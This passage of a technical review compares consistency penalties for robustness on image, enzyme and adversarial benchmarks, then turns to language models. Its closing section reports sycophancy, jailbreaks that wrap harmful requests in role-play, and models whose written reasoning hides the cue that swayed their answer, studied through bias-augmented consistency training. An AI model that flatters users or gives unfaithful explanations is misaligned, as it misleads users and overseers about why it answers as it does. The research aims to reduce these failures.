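| Worst-case partner, with penalty | 88.3% | 49.7% | 71.1% |

Worst-case augmentation accounts for 18.5 of the 25.7 points between plain training and the best method, and the penalty accounts for the other 7.2. For anticlockwise rotations, which no network was trained on, most of the gain comes from the penalty, which adds 10.0 or 11.5 points, while augmentation alone adds at most 1.5.

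This is the clearest sign in either study that agreement on pairs can extend to alterations outside the training range. Part of the gain may come from the classifier being better overall, because the penalty also raised accuracy on upright images, from 81.2% to 84.9% with fixed partners and from 74.7% to 87.1% with worst-case ones. The table includes no measure of variation between runs.

Worst-case partners do not always give higher accuracy than fixed ones. In the published version, Wang and colleagues added the penalty to three architectures designed for rotation. Worst-case partners gave higher accuracy on two of them, by 1.6 and 4.6 points. On the third, the Equivariant Transformer Network, fixed partners raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.1%, while worst-case partners raised it only to 57.7%.

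The penalty is also weak against changes of contrast. In the 2020 version, it reduced worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.7% to 63.3% with fixed partners and from 67.1% to 63.3% with worst-case partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search for worst-case partners kept selecting the quarter-strength images, which are hard to recognise, over the others.

The result for fixed partners also weakens the evidence from the published table, where the penalty's largest gain, 5.7 points, is for contrast. The 2020 experiments left out the usual augmentations and batch normalisation, a standard way to stabilise training. The gain from the penalty evidently depends on such details.

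On larger datasets, the penalty's contribution ranged from small to very large. On sketches of ImageNet's classes, plain training reached 12.0% accuracy. The penalty raised accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1% with fixed partners and from 14.3% to 14.9% with worst-case ones. The published version adds Representation Self-Challenging, a competing method that uses no pairs, which reached 16.1%.

On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, the penalty lowered the mean corruption error from 76.3% to 75.6% with fixed partners and from 74.8% to 64.6% with worst-case ones. AugMix's error was 68.4%. However, Wang and colleagues report that their method reached 64.6% after continued fine-tuning with decreasing learning rates, so the penalty may not account for the full 10.2-point drop.

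The 2020 version also tested assumption A2 of the bound on worst-case error. A2 requires the model's output for an altered copy to be closer to its output for the original than to its output for any other example. For 1,000 digits rotated by 60 degrees, A2 held for 0.5% of the images after plain training, 15.2% after augmented training and 99.9% after training with the penalty and worst-case partners. The 99.9% fell to 71.1% when half the training digits were slightly rotated copies of the other half. So A2 can be realistic for a penalised model on simple images.

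### Seven penalties on five datasets

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*, hereafter the LAM study, moves from artificial alterations to shifts in background, style, camera and hospital. It compares LAM, two simpler true-class penalties and four older penalties on whole vectors:

| Dataset | What changes at test time | Network | Data used to choose λ |
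|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Background | CLIP vision transformer | Training domain |
| NICO | Setting, such as "on the beach" | CLIP vision transformer | Training domain |
| PACS | Image style | CLIP ResNet-50 | Training domains |
| iWildCam | Camera location | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | Other cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | DenseNet-121, not pretrained | Another hospital |

Each penalty was tested once with RandAugment and once with targeted augmentation, giving ten comparisons with augmented training. RandAugment covered all the training images. Targeted augmentation covered all images in iWildCam and Camelyon17, but only about 5% in ImageNet-9 and NICO and 10% in PACS.

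The next table shows the average OOD score over the five datasets (macro F1 for iWildCam, accuracy for the others). It also shows how often each penalty scored below augmented training, and how often the shortfall exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

| Training method | RandAugment | Targeted | Below augmented training | Below by more than the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented training | 76.6 | 78.7 | – | – |
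| KL matching | 77.2 | 80.1 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| JS matching | 76.3 | 79.4 | 6 of 10 | 1 |
| Logit matching | 76.2 | 78.6 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| Feature matching | 75.4 | 79.0 | 7 of 10 | 2 |
| Target probability matching | 77.1 | 79.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Target logit matching | 76.8 | 80.0 | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| LAM | 78.2 | 81.1 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The four older penalties scored below augmented training in 23 of 40 comparisons, but only nine of those shortfalls stand out from the variation between runs. Six of the nine came from logit matching and none from KL matching. KL matching was the best older penalty in these comparisons, but on CIFAR-10 the KL divergence had the lowest average worst-case accuracy of the six penalties.

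LAM was more accurate than augmented training in all ten comparisons. By the same standard, six of the ten gains are larger than the variation between runs: both on iWildCam, both on Camelyon17, and those on ImageNet-9 and PACS with targeted partners. With RandAugment, the gains on ImageNet-9, NICO and PACS were at most 0.5 points. These results come from the paper that proposed LAM, which is a reason to treat its small leads over the other penalties with care.

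Plain training averaged 71.4 across the five datasets. Targeted augmentation added 7.3 points, and the LAM penalty added another 2.4. When RandAugment was used instead, it added 5.2 points and LAM another 1.6. Much of the gain from targeted augmentation came from Camelyon17, where it alone raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.5%. On the other four datasets, LAM added nearly as much as targeted augmentation, an average of 2.2 points compared with 2.8.

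Knowing which images are paired also seems to help more than knowing which domain they come from. The LAM study trained six other domain generalisation methods on the same targeted images. Four of them, including domain-adversarial training, treated the augmented images as a separate domain, and the other two added them to the training set. The six methods' averages ranged from 75.2 to 78.8, and KL, JS and feature matching all scored above 78.8.

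The gain is smaller on large pretrained models. For iWildCam, the LAM study fine-tuned two versions of CLIP's large vision transformer with FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), a method that keeps CLIP's original image-and-text loss:

| Model | FLYP | With targeted augmentation | With LAM as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 46.0 | 47.1 | 48.7 |

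On the larger models, LAM added 1.3 and 1.6 points of macro F1, compared with 4.7 on the smaller ResNet-50. These gains were still slightly larger than those from the augmented images. The table does not report variation between runs. It also omits the other six penalties, so it cannot show whether LAM keeps its lead over them on the larger models.

### Why the two studies disagree

The LAM study cites Wang and colleagues' result and uses the same squared distance between logits, so the formula cannot be the cause. The data offer a better starting point. Logit matching's average hides two large effects that nearly cancel:

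| Logit matching compared with augmented training | RandAugment | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| NICO | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| PACS | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| iWildCam | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| Camelyon17 | +3.6 | +2.9 |

The Camelyon17 experiments most resemble those in the first study. The targeted augmentations change the whole image but leave its content in place, the network is not pretrained, and λ is chosen using shifted data. Logit matching helped in both studies under these conditions.

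The iWildCam result is harder to explain. Losing animals in the background is unlikely to be the main cause, since the shortfall was larger with RandAugment, which usually keeps them. Pretraining may contribute, because the network's features may already respond little to simple changes of colour or position, leaving less for the penalty to correct. This is a guess, since neither study trained the same network with and without pretraining.

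The objectives also differ in where they apply the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues seem to apply it to both members of a pair, whereas the LAM study applies it only to the training examples. If a penalty did not help and the search chose a tiny λ, Wang and colleagues' method could therefore still benefit from training on augmented data. In the LAM study, a tiny λ would lose the benefit of the augmented images.

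The iWildCam figures are consistent with this explanation. With RandAugment, logit matching scored 29.6, close to the 30.2 of plain training, while augmented training scored 33.8. With targeted partners, logit matching scored 34.3, 4.1 points above plain training but 2.2 below augmented training with the same kind of partners. A fairer test of the penalty itself would give all the methods the same labelled partners.

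The search for λ also differed. Wang and colleagues tried eight values from 10⁻⁷ to 1 in the published version and nine from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ in the earlier one. The LAM study reports only the values it used. On iWildCam, these were 5 for LAM and KL matching and 0.05 for logit matching, which shows how differently the penalties are scaled. But for ImageNet-9, NICO and PACS, it lists the same values for all three penalties. If λ was not tuned separately for each penalty on those datasets, the comparison may disadvantage logit matching.

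An upper limit of 1 on the penalty weight can disadvantage penalties on probabilities. AugMix uses a weight of 12 for its JS penalty, and KL matching used 5 on iWildCam. The limit may be one reason Wang and colleagues found that penalties worked much worse on probabilities than on logits. But logits also did better on rotated digits in the wider search in the 2020 version, where the squared distance gave a worst-case accuracy of 95.3% on logits and 93.9% on probabilities, compared with 93.4% for augmented training.

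Validation data affect the choice of λ more directly. Suppose a model scores 95% on familiar images and 70% on shifted ones at λ = 0, and 94% and 78% at λ = 5. A developer who validates on familiar images will choose λ = 0 and conclude that the penalty is useless, while one who validates on shifted images, such as those from another hospital, will choose λ = 5. The LAM study could choose λ using shifted data only for iWildCam and Camelyon17, so its results for the other three datasets may understate how much the penalties can help.

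Wang and colleagues went further and reported results for the λ with the highest worst-case accuracy, a measure that includes the test transformations. A developer rarely has that information before deployment, so their figures are closer to the best each penalty can achieve than to what ordinary tuning would find. The choice of validation data cannot explain logit matching's poor result on iWildCam, however, because the LAM study tuned λ on other cameras.

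The two studies probably rank the KL divergence differently because they apply it to different quantities. The LAM study applies it to probabilities, whereas Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a divergence over logits. Logits can be negative and need not sum to one, so the formula may be undefined unless a softmax is applied first.

Their digit results suggest that something went wrong. In the 2020 version, training with the KL penalty on altered texture ended at 9.8% accuracy, which is the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so the network apparently gave the same answer for every image. The penalty weight was probably not too large, because the search included λ = 10⁻⁴. In the published version, the corresponding figure is 68.7% with a spread of 41 points, about what two normal runs and one such failure would produce. These results are not good evidence against KL matching on probabilities.

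### Enzyme kinetics

The penalty is also used in scientific prediction, where test examples often differ from the training data. In *Pseudodata-guided Invariant Representation Learning Boosts the Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wu, Nie and colleagues (2026) predict two properties of an enzyme acting on a molecule. The turnover number k_cat is the maximum number of molecules that one enzyme site converts per second. The Michaelis constant K_m is the concentration of the molecule at which the reaction runs at half its maximum speed.

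The method makes a partner for each enzyme–molecule combination by hiding 10% of the amino acids in the enzyme's sequence and altering the molecule. It either rewrites the molecule's text formula in an equivalent form or hides some atoms while leaving rings, functional groups and reactive centres intact. The penalty is the squared distance between the features of the original combination and those of its partner. Wu and colleagues added this penalty to four existing predictors without changing their architecture.

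The hardest test contains enzymes from the split with a 40% limit on sequence identity. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain, without and with the method:

| Predictor | k_cat | K_m |
|---|---|---|
| DLKCat | 0.102 → 0.132 | 0.353 → 0.392 |
| UniKP | 0.260 → 0.312 | 0.449 → 0.462 |
| CatPred | 0.365 → 0.368 | 0.475 → 0.478 |
| OmniESI | 0.342 → 0.410 | 0.472 → 0.519 |

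R² rose in all 32 comparisons across the four predictors, two properties and four levels of sequence similarity. This is encouraging, but the comparisons are not independent because they share data. Wu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, so gains of 0.003 could be due to chance. The largest relative improvement, 145%, came from a predictor that started out very weak, with R² rising from 0.108 to 0.265.

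Their ablations vary the share of hidden material and the penalty weight. Hiding 10% worked best in most cases, and hiding more tended to reduce accuracy, probably by removing information that determines the reaction. For K_m with OmniESI, the average R² over the four test sets changed little over a very wide range of weights:

| λ | Average R² |
|---|---|
| No method added | 0.524 |
| 0.005 | 0.541 |
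| 0.05 | 0.546 |
| 0.5 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.553 |
| 50 | 0.544 |

A hundredth of the best weight already gave about half the gain. The squared distances may be large enough for even this weight to matter, or part of the gain may come from chance or other differences in training. A run with the same code and λ = 0 would help distinguish these explanations. The study also lacks an augmented-training comparison, which would use the original measurements as labels for the altered enzymes and molecules, so the penalty's contribution cannot be separated from that of the new examples.

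In a final test, Wu and colleagues used the strongest model to predict whether each of 17 engineered variants of two enzymes was more or less efficient than the natural form, and it was right for 13. They do not report a result for the same model without the penalty, and if most of the variants were improvements, always predicting an improvement might have done as well.

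## When a consistency penalty lowers accuracy

The older penalties scored below augmented training in more than half of their comparisons on the five datasets, and chance explains only some of those shortfalls. The remedy depends on the cause. A smaller λ helps if the penalty has overwhelmed the ordinary loss, but it doesn't fix a pair whose two images show different animals.

### A second animal in the photograph

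*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* tests what happens when a partner loses information about other classes. It uses iWildCam-N, a dataset in which every wildlife photograph has a second, smaller animal. The dataset omits the "empty" class of photographs without animals.

Targeted augmentation removes the second animal from the partner, while RandAugment usually keeps it. The scores are macro F1 on new cameras:

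| Training method | RandAugment | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented training | 27.6 | 28.2 |
| KL matching | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| JS matching | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| Logit matching | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| Feature matching | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Target probability matching | 28.0 | 28.3 |
| Target logit matching | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| LAM | 28.4 | 29.8 |

With targeted partners, the shortfalls of all four whole-vector penalties exceed the variation between runs. But some of these penalties also fell short on the original photographs, so a better test of the explanation is how much the added animals changed each gap. The next table gives the average difference from augmented training:

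| Penalties and partners | Original iWildCam | iWildCam-N |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector, RandAugment | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Whole-vector, targeted | +0.4 | −3.0 |
| True-class, RandAugment | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| True-class, targeted | +2.9 | +0.8 |

With the added animals, the whole-vector penalties lost 3.4 points when augmentation removed those animals and nothing when it usually kept them, which fits the explanation well. The true-class penalties also lost about two points of their advantage with targeted partners, perhaps because all classes share the same features.

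The test photographs also contain second animals, and the correct answer is always the larger one, so a network that only ignored small animals would lose little accuracy on this test. The damage probably extends to the features the network needs to recognize the same species when it is the labelled animal. The LAM study reports no score for plain training on iWildCam-N, so it is unclear whether the whole-vector penalties were worse than using no partners.

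A developer can respond by switching to a true-class penalty or by copying every animal into the partner. The problem should largely disappear when there are only two classes. The LAM study gives this as the reason JS matching beat LAM on Camelyon17 with targeted partners (94.8% against 93.5%).

### When augmentation already covers the shift

Here a penalty adds computation and another setting to tune, for little gain. Huang and colleagues tested this on Rotated MNIST. They rotated the augmented digits either weakly, by up to 30 degrees, or strongly, by any angle. The test digits could be at any angle, and some training labels were wrong.

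With weak rotation, augmented training was much more accurate than plain training, and both KL matching and DAIR improved on it. DAIR was more robust as the share of wrong labels grew. Its square root weakens the penalty on examples with a high loss, which are often mislabelled. With strong rotation, no penalty improved on augmented training.

A linear example by Huang and colleagues shows how the advantage shrinks as the augmentation gets stronger. The label is y = x + ε, where x has variance 1 and the noise ε has variance 0.25. During training, the model also receives a misleading input s, which equals the label. In the augmented copy of each example, s = ½y + n, where n is random noise. At test time s is always zero, so the best model has a weight of 1 on x and 0 on s.

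With unlimited data, augmented training gives s the weight

w_s = 0.75 / (0.875 + 2σ_n²)

where σ_n² is the variance of n, and gives x the weight 1 − 0.75w_s. The results for three strengths of augmentation are:

| Variance of n | Weight on s | Weight on x | Extra squared error at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.0007 |

DAIR with an infinite λ finds the best weights in all three cases, so it removes a large error when the augmentation is weak and almost none when the augmentation is strong.

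Coverage also depends on how many examples have augmented partners. On rotated digits with weak augmentation, DAIR with partners for 10% of the training images beat augmented training with partners for all of them. With partners for 20–30%, DAIR did about as well as with partners for all. A developer who can produce only a few partners, or only mild ones, thus has more to gain from a penalty than one who can simulate the whole test shift.

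### When λ is too large

Wang and colleagues warn that a large penalty weight λ pushes the model towards giving every image the same output and ignoring other patterns in the data. Training may reach such constant outputs first and stay there, even though they are not the best solution if some model is both accurate and consistent, however large λ is.

Huang and colleagues observed this with the absolute difference between losses. On Colored MNIST with λ = 100, the classification loss never fell below that of a random classifier. On rotated digits, large penalty weights led to 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes, and tuning the step size did not help. DAIR avoided the problem on Colored MNIST because its penalty starts out weaker.

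Such large weights are often unnecessary. If training finds the minimum of the DAIR objective, the total there cannot exceed log K, the loss of the constant solution with K equally common classes, and the ordinary loss is never negative. The average penalty must therefore satisfy

average penalty ≤ (log K) / λ

For ten classes, the limit on the penalty is 0.23 at λ = 10 and 0.023 at λ = 100. If a pair's penalty equals the limit and its original example has a loss of 0.01, the augmented example has a loss of about 0.34 at λ = 10 and 0.06 at λ = 100. Raising λ further can remove only the remaining difference between the two losses.

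A larger λ also slows training. For logistic regression with DAIR, Huang and colleagues prove that after T steps of gradient descent the size of the gradient is at most proportional to

(1 + λ√(D_x D_θ)) · D_x² / √T

where D_x and D_θ are limits on the size of the inputs and the weights. If D_x and D_θ are both 1, going from λ = 1 to λ = 9 makes the bound five times as large, and it takes 25 times as many steps to bring it back down.

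This is a worst case, and their own simulation with the optimiser Adam slowed down far less. It needed 81 steps at λ = 0.5, 152 at λ = 100 and 803 at λ = 10,000. Training a neural network on rotated digits with weak augmentation showed a larger effect:

| λ | Accuracy after 40 epochs | Accuracy after 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| 8.85 | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| 16.23 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
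| 100 | 47.0% | 69.4% |

After 40 epochs (passes through the training data), λ = 8.85 looks best and λ = 16.23 looks too large, but after 160 epochs, 16.23 does better than 8.85. Part of the apparent harm from a large λ therefore came from stopping training too early, although λ = 100 was still far behind after 160 epochs.

In visual question answering, the trade-off was between accuracy and consistency. Huang and colleagues used edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, as in the kitchen example. In the table, accuracy is measured on the standard validation questions. Consistency is the share of correctly answered questions that the model still answers correctly after the edit.

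| Training method | Accuracy | Consistency | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.2% | 94.6% | 8.6% |
| Augmented training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 7.5% |
| DAIR, λ = 0.72 | 64.9% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| DAIR, λ = 1 | 64.8% | 96.1% | 6.3% |
| DAIR, λ = 2.68 | 62.5% | 96.6% | 5.2% |
| DAIR, λ = 10 | 57.7% | 97.7% | 3.9% |

Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased consistency by 1.6 points but lowered accuracy by 7. Over the same range, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong fell only from 2.5% to 1.3%.

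The consistency score leaves out questions that the model got wrong before the edit, so it can also rise when the model answers only the easy questions correctly. Multiplying accuracy by consistency gives a rough estimate of how often the model is right both before and after the edit, though the two figures come from different sets of questions. This estimate falls from 62% at λ = 1 to 56% at λ = 10.

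Every run lasted 40 epochs, so slow training may also account for some of this loss of accuracy. Some may come from edited examples being harder than their originals, which more training would not fix.

### Invariance to something that matters

A penalty on whole predictions is obviously harmful when augmentation changes the correct output. In the dialogue task, for instance, KL matching lowered the share of turns with a completely correct record from 48.4% to 40.5% on unfamiliar names. The harm is harder to notice when alterations are harmless individually but harmful together.

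Suppose a developer pairs every image with a copy rotated by 10 degrees, then pairs that copy with one rotated by another 10 degrees, and so on. Each pair looks valid, but 18 steps turn a 6 into a 9. If every pair must agree exactly, the model has to give both digits the same output. A finite penalty allows the output to change a little between pairs. If the logit for "6" must fall by 6 over the whole sequence, equal steps of one third give a total squared distance of 18 × (⅓)² = 2, compared with 6² = 36 if the 6 were paired directly with the 9.

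Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that ordinary networks can already be too invariant. On both MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. One reason they identified is that the standard cross-entropy loss does not encourage a network to use all the task-relevant features. A consistency penalty does not encourage a network to use them all either.

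In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) connected this problem with training for robustness. They made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers assigned but not the model's prediction. Models trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to this failure. If the permitted changes are large enough to turn one digit into another, a model that gives the same prediction for all of them will get some wrong.

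An alteration may also suit most classes and harm a few. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, found that random cropping lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's "barn spider" class from 68% to 46%. A 22-point fall in one of 1,000 equally common classes lowers average accuracy by only 0.022 points, so small gains in other classes can outweigh it. The experiment used augmentation without a consistency penalty, so it does not show that requiring agreement on the same crops would make the problem worse, though it could.

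Huang and colleagues tested the DAIR consistency penalty on rotated digits. The original training digits lay on their sides, their augmented partners were at other angles, and the test digits were upright. DAIR raised average accuracy from 72.0% with augmented training to 86.6%. Accuracy rose for all ten digits, by between 2.8 points (for 0) and 28.6 points (for 4). An upside-down 6 keeps the label "6" in this dataset. Of the upright sixes that the DAIR model classified correctly, it also classified 92.8% correctly when they were turned upside down. Details of handwriting evidently helped it tell an upside-down 6 from a 9.

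Lower accuracy on familiar images does not prove that the model has lost something it needs. On ImageNet-9, Huang and colleagues paired each photograph with a copy on a random background:

| Training method | Original photographs | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.4% | 38.6% |
| Augmented training | 64.0% | 58.1% |
| KL matching | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| DAIR | 72.9% | 63.5% |

Augmented training lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 5.4 points, as one might expect if the background had been useful evidence. But training with either penalty gave higher accuracy on these photographs than plain training did, so treating different backgrounds alike does not necessarily lower accuracy.

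If accuracy falls on particular classes, the developer can limit the alteration for those classes, for example by using milder crops for small animals. Lowering λ for every class is less precise because it also reduces the benefit for classes the alteration doesn't harm.

### When agreement only looks like robustness

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model err. Adversarial training searches for such changes to the training images and trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) added a consistency penalty on the difference between the logits for an image and its adversarial version. This penalty resembles CoRe's, but it pairs each image with a deliberately difficult version of itself instead of another photograph of the same object.

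The paper claimed an accuracy of 27.9% under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for adversarial training alone. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released model with a longer search for harmful changes to the images. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it assigned the attacker's chosen wrong class to 98.6% of the images. The method's developers acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The new test therefore disproves the claim for the released model but does not directly disprove it for the model that produced the 27.9% figure.

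The penalty can leave so much disagreement because it applies only to the partner that the search finds. A network can reduce the penalty by giving similar outputs for all permitted changes, or by making the harmful changes harder to find. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the penalty sometimes made the surface bumpier. A search that follows the slope of the loss then needs more steps, but the harmful changes still exist.

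Engstrom and colleagues also identify two ways logit pairing differs from standard adversarial training. It computes part of its ordinary loss on unaltered images, whereas the standard method trains only on altered ones. It also trains against changes chosen to produce a particular wrong class, and resisting those is a weaker property than resisting any change that causes an error.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more versions of the method on three datasets. They included two cheaper alternatives that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing compares the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table compares accuracy under a standard search with accuracy under the strongest one they tried:

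| Model | No attack | Standard search | Strongest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial logit pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |

The cheaper methods gave almost no real protection. Adversarial logit pairing did better in some settings when combined with adversarial training. Each cell below gives the accuracy under the strongest search without and then with the penalty:

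| Share of adversarial images in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 88.2% → 89.9% | 7.3% → 10.5% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| All | 88.0% → 85.7% | 6.7% → 6.4% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

The penalty helped when half of the training images were adversarial, but made little difference or did harm when all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain of 0.2 points in the last row came with a loss of 4.2 points on unaltered images. Each test used 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues could not determine whether the larger gains reflect real robustness or a harder search, because a search gives only an upper limit on accuracy.

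TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), also penalises disagreement, but it chooses the image it pairs with the original differently. The paper divides robust error into natural error, which is the error on unaltered images, and boundary error, which comes from images that the model classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to alter the prediction. If natural error is 15% and boundary error is 30%, robust error is 45%.

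The TRADES objective has a term for each part:

ℓ(x, y) + β · max KL divergence between the predictions for x and x′

where the maximum is over all permitted altered copies x′ and β plays the role of λ. The penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Its search looks for the copy with the largest disagreement, so training reduces the same quantity that the search maximises. Adversarial logit pairing instead looks for the copy with the highest ordinary loss and then penalises a different quantity, the distance between logits.

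Huang and colleagues compared TRADES with other methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 48.4% |
| DAIR, λ = 6 | 83.0% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 81.7% | 52.9% |
| DAIR, λ = 16.7 | 81.3% | 53.4% |

TRADES was 1.2 points less accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images and 4.5 points more accurate under attack. The two DAIR rows show a similar trade-off as λ increases. Given the logit-pairing results, the accuracies under attack are best treated as upper limits, because they come from one standard search of limited length. Choosing a better partner for the original example does not remove this concern, because TRADES also uses a search to approximate its maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that tests can overestimate the robustness of TRADES too.

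Unlabelled images can help limit the loss in ordinary accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) first trains a standard model and uses its predictions as targets for the unlabelled images. It then trains a robust model on these images and the labelled ones, with a KL penalty on altered copies of both sets. This encourages the robust model to keep the standard model's predictions on ordinary images and to change them less when the images are altered, but that model may also copy the standard model's mistakes.

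### Checks before and during training

Before choosing a penalty, a developer should check a random sample of pairs to see whether the augmented example preserves the information about every class or only the labelled one. If 100 pairs contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. Each class should be sampled separately, because 100 pairs spread over 100 classes would probably miss an alteration that ruins a single class.

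The next step is to run augmented training without a penalty. If the model's accuracy is already about the same on originals, partners and a validation set with a realistic shift, a penalty has little left to improve. Otherwise, this run is the baseline for the run with the penalty, and both runs should use the same labelled partners. The search for λ should include zero and cover several orders of magnitude. For their adversarial experiments, Huang and colleagues tried ten logarithmically spaced values between 0.1 and 100.

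During training, a single total loss hides most of these problems. The following checks can reveal them:

1. Record the ordinary loss and the penalty separately. With ten equally common classes, an ordinary loss that stays near 2.3 while the penalty approaches zero points to constant outputs.
2. Count how often the model is right on both members of a pair, as a share of all pairs. Unlike the consistency score, this count falls if the model becomes stable by getting more originals wrong.
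3. Compare the accuracy of each class with its accuracy under augmented training. For small classes, repeat the run before blaming the penalty, because a few images can change the result by several points.
4. If the largest values of λ do worst, continue those runs for longer. Accuracy that is still rising suggests unfinished training. A plateau below the baseline suggests that the pairs or the penalty conflict with the task.
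5. Apply the nearest-neighbour test of Wang and colleagues to held-out images. If a network gives every image the same output, all the distances are equal and the choice of neighbours is arbitrary, so the score is close to its minimum. A simple average of the distances between pairs would be zero and look perfect.

Claims of robustness to deliberately chosen changes need a separate test. It should search for changes that cause errors, run longer than the search used in training, and start from many random points. Mosbach and colleagues found images for which only a few of 10,000 starting points led to an error. If accuracy keeps falling as the search gets longer, the test is still overestimating the model's robustness.

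## Paired prompts in language models

The prompt changes that mislead a language model are often ordinary sentences. A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to the wrong answer when the user adds "I think it's B". Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness by surrounding a harmful request with extra text, such as a role-playing scenario, so that the model fulfils a request it would refuse if asked directly.

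Both failures can be described with pairs of examples. The original example is a clean prompt, and the augmented example is the same prompt with an irrelevant cue added. The cue should not change the correct output, whereas replacing a restaurant's name in dialogue state tracking does change it. The two prompts are therefore close to an all-class pair, and a penalty can compare whole responses.

Whether the cue is irrelevant depends on the user. During training, a developer can choose the suggested answer at random so that it carries no information. But real users are often right, and a model that ignores their opinions loses some useful evidence, as a wildlife classifier does when it ignores habitat.

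For language models, out-of-distribution tests use kinds of cues and sets of questions that were absent from training, rather than data from a new hospital or camera.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models rarely mention the cue in the prompt that swayed their answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different answer, it wrote that oil can break down and add nutrients. Each explanation looks plausible by itself, so a reader who sees only one cannot tell that the cue determined it.

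Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. The model responds to the clean prompt, and the developer saves the response, including the reasoning.
2. The developer adds a suggestion in favour of a randomly chosen answer to the prompt.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to produce the saved response when it receives the altered prompt.

BCT doesn't require correct labels. If the saved response is a random draw from the original model's responses to the clean prompt, BCT amounts to KL matching with a fixed target, as in UDA. The fixed target also discourages collapse. A model that gave the same response to every prompt would have a high loss, because the saved responses differ.

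Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 of these examples, plus 10,000 general instructions to preserve its other abilities. They also trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts, to separate the effect of the pairs from that of further fine-tuning. The only cue in training was a user's suggested answer. The tests added eight other cues and used different questions from those in training.

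The table gives the biased reasoning rate. For most cues, this is how much more often the model chooses a particular wrong answer when the cue favours it than without the cue. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it is how often the answer changes.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
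| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Outcome of a bet, when the question is whether it was worthwhile | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
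| Average of the eight new cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

On the new cues, BCT lowered the average rate by 16 points and the control lowered it by 5, so most of the improvement came from the pairs. Varying the wording of the training cue also helped. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion in the main experiment, and 63% of the original bias on new cues remained. With a single wording, 80% remained.

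BCT did not reduce the effect of option order. There is no added text for the model to ignore, and no clean prompt exists, because the options must appear in some order. BCT also did not make answers more stable when the question was reworded. The entropy of answers across ten paraphrases rose from 1.01 to 1.10 bits with both BCT and the control.

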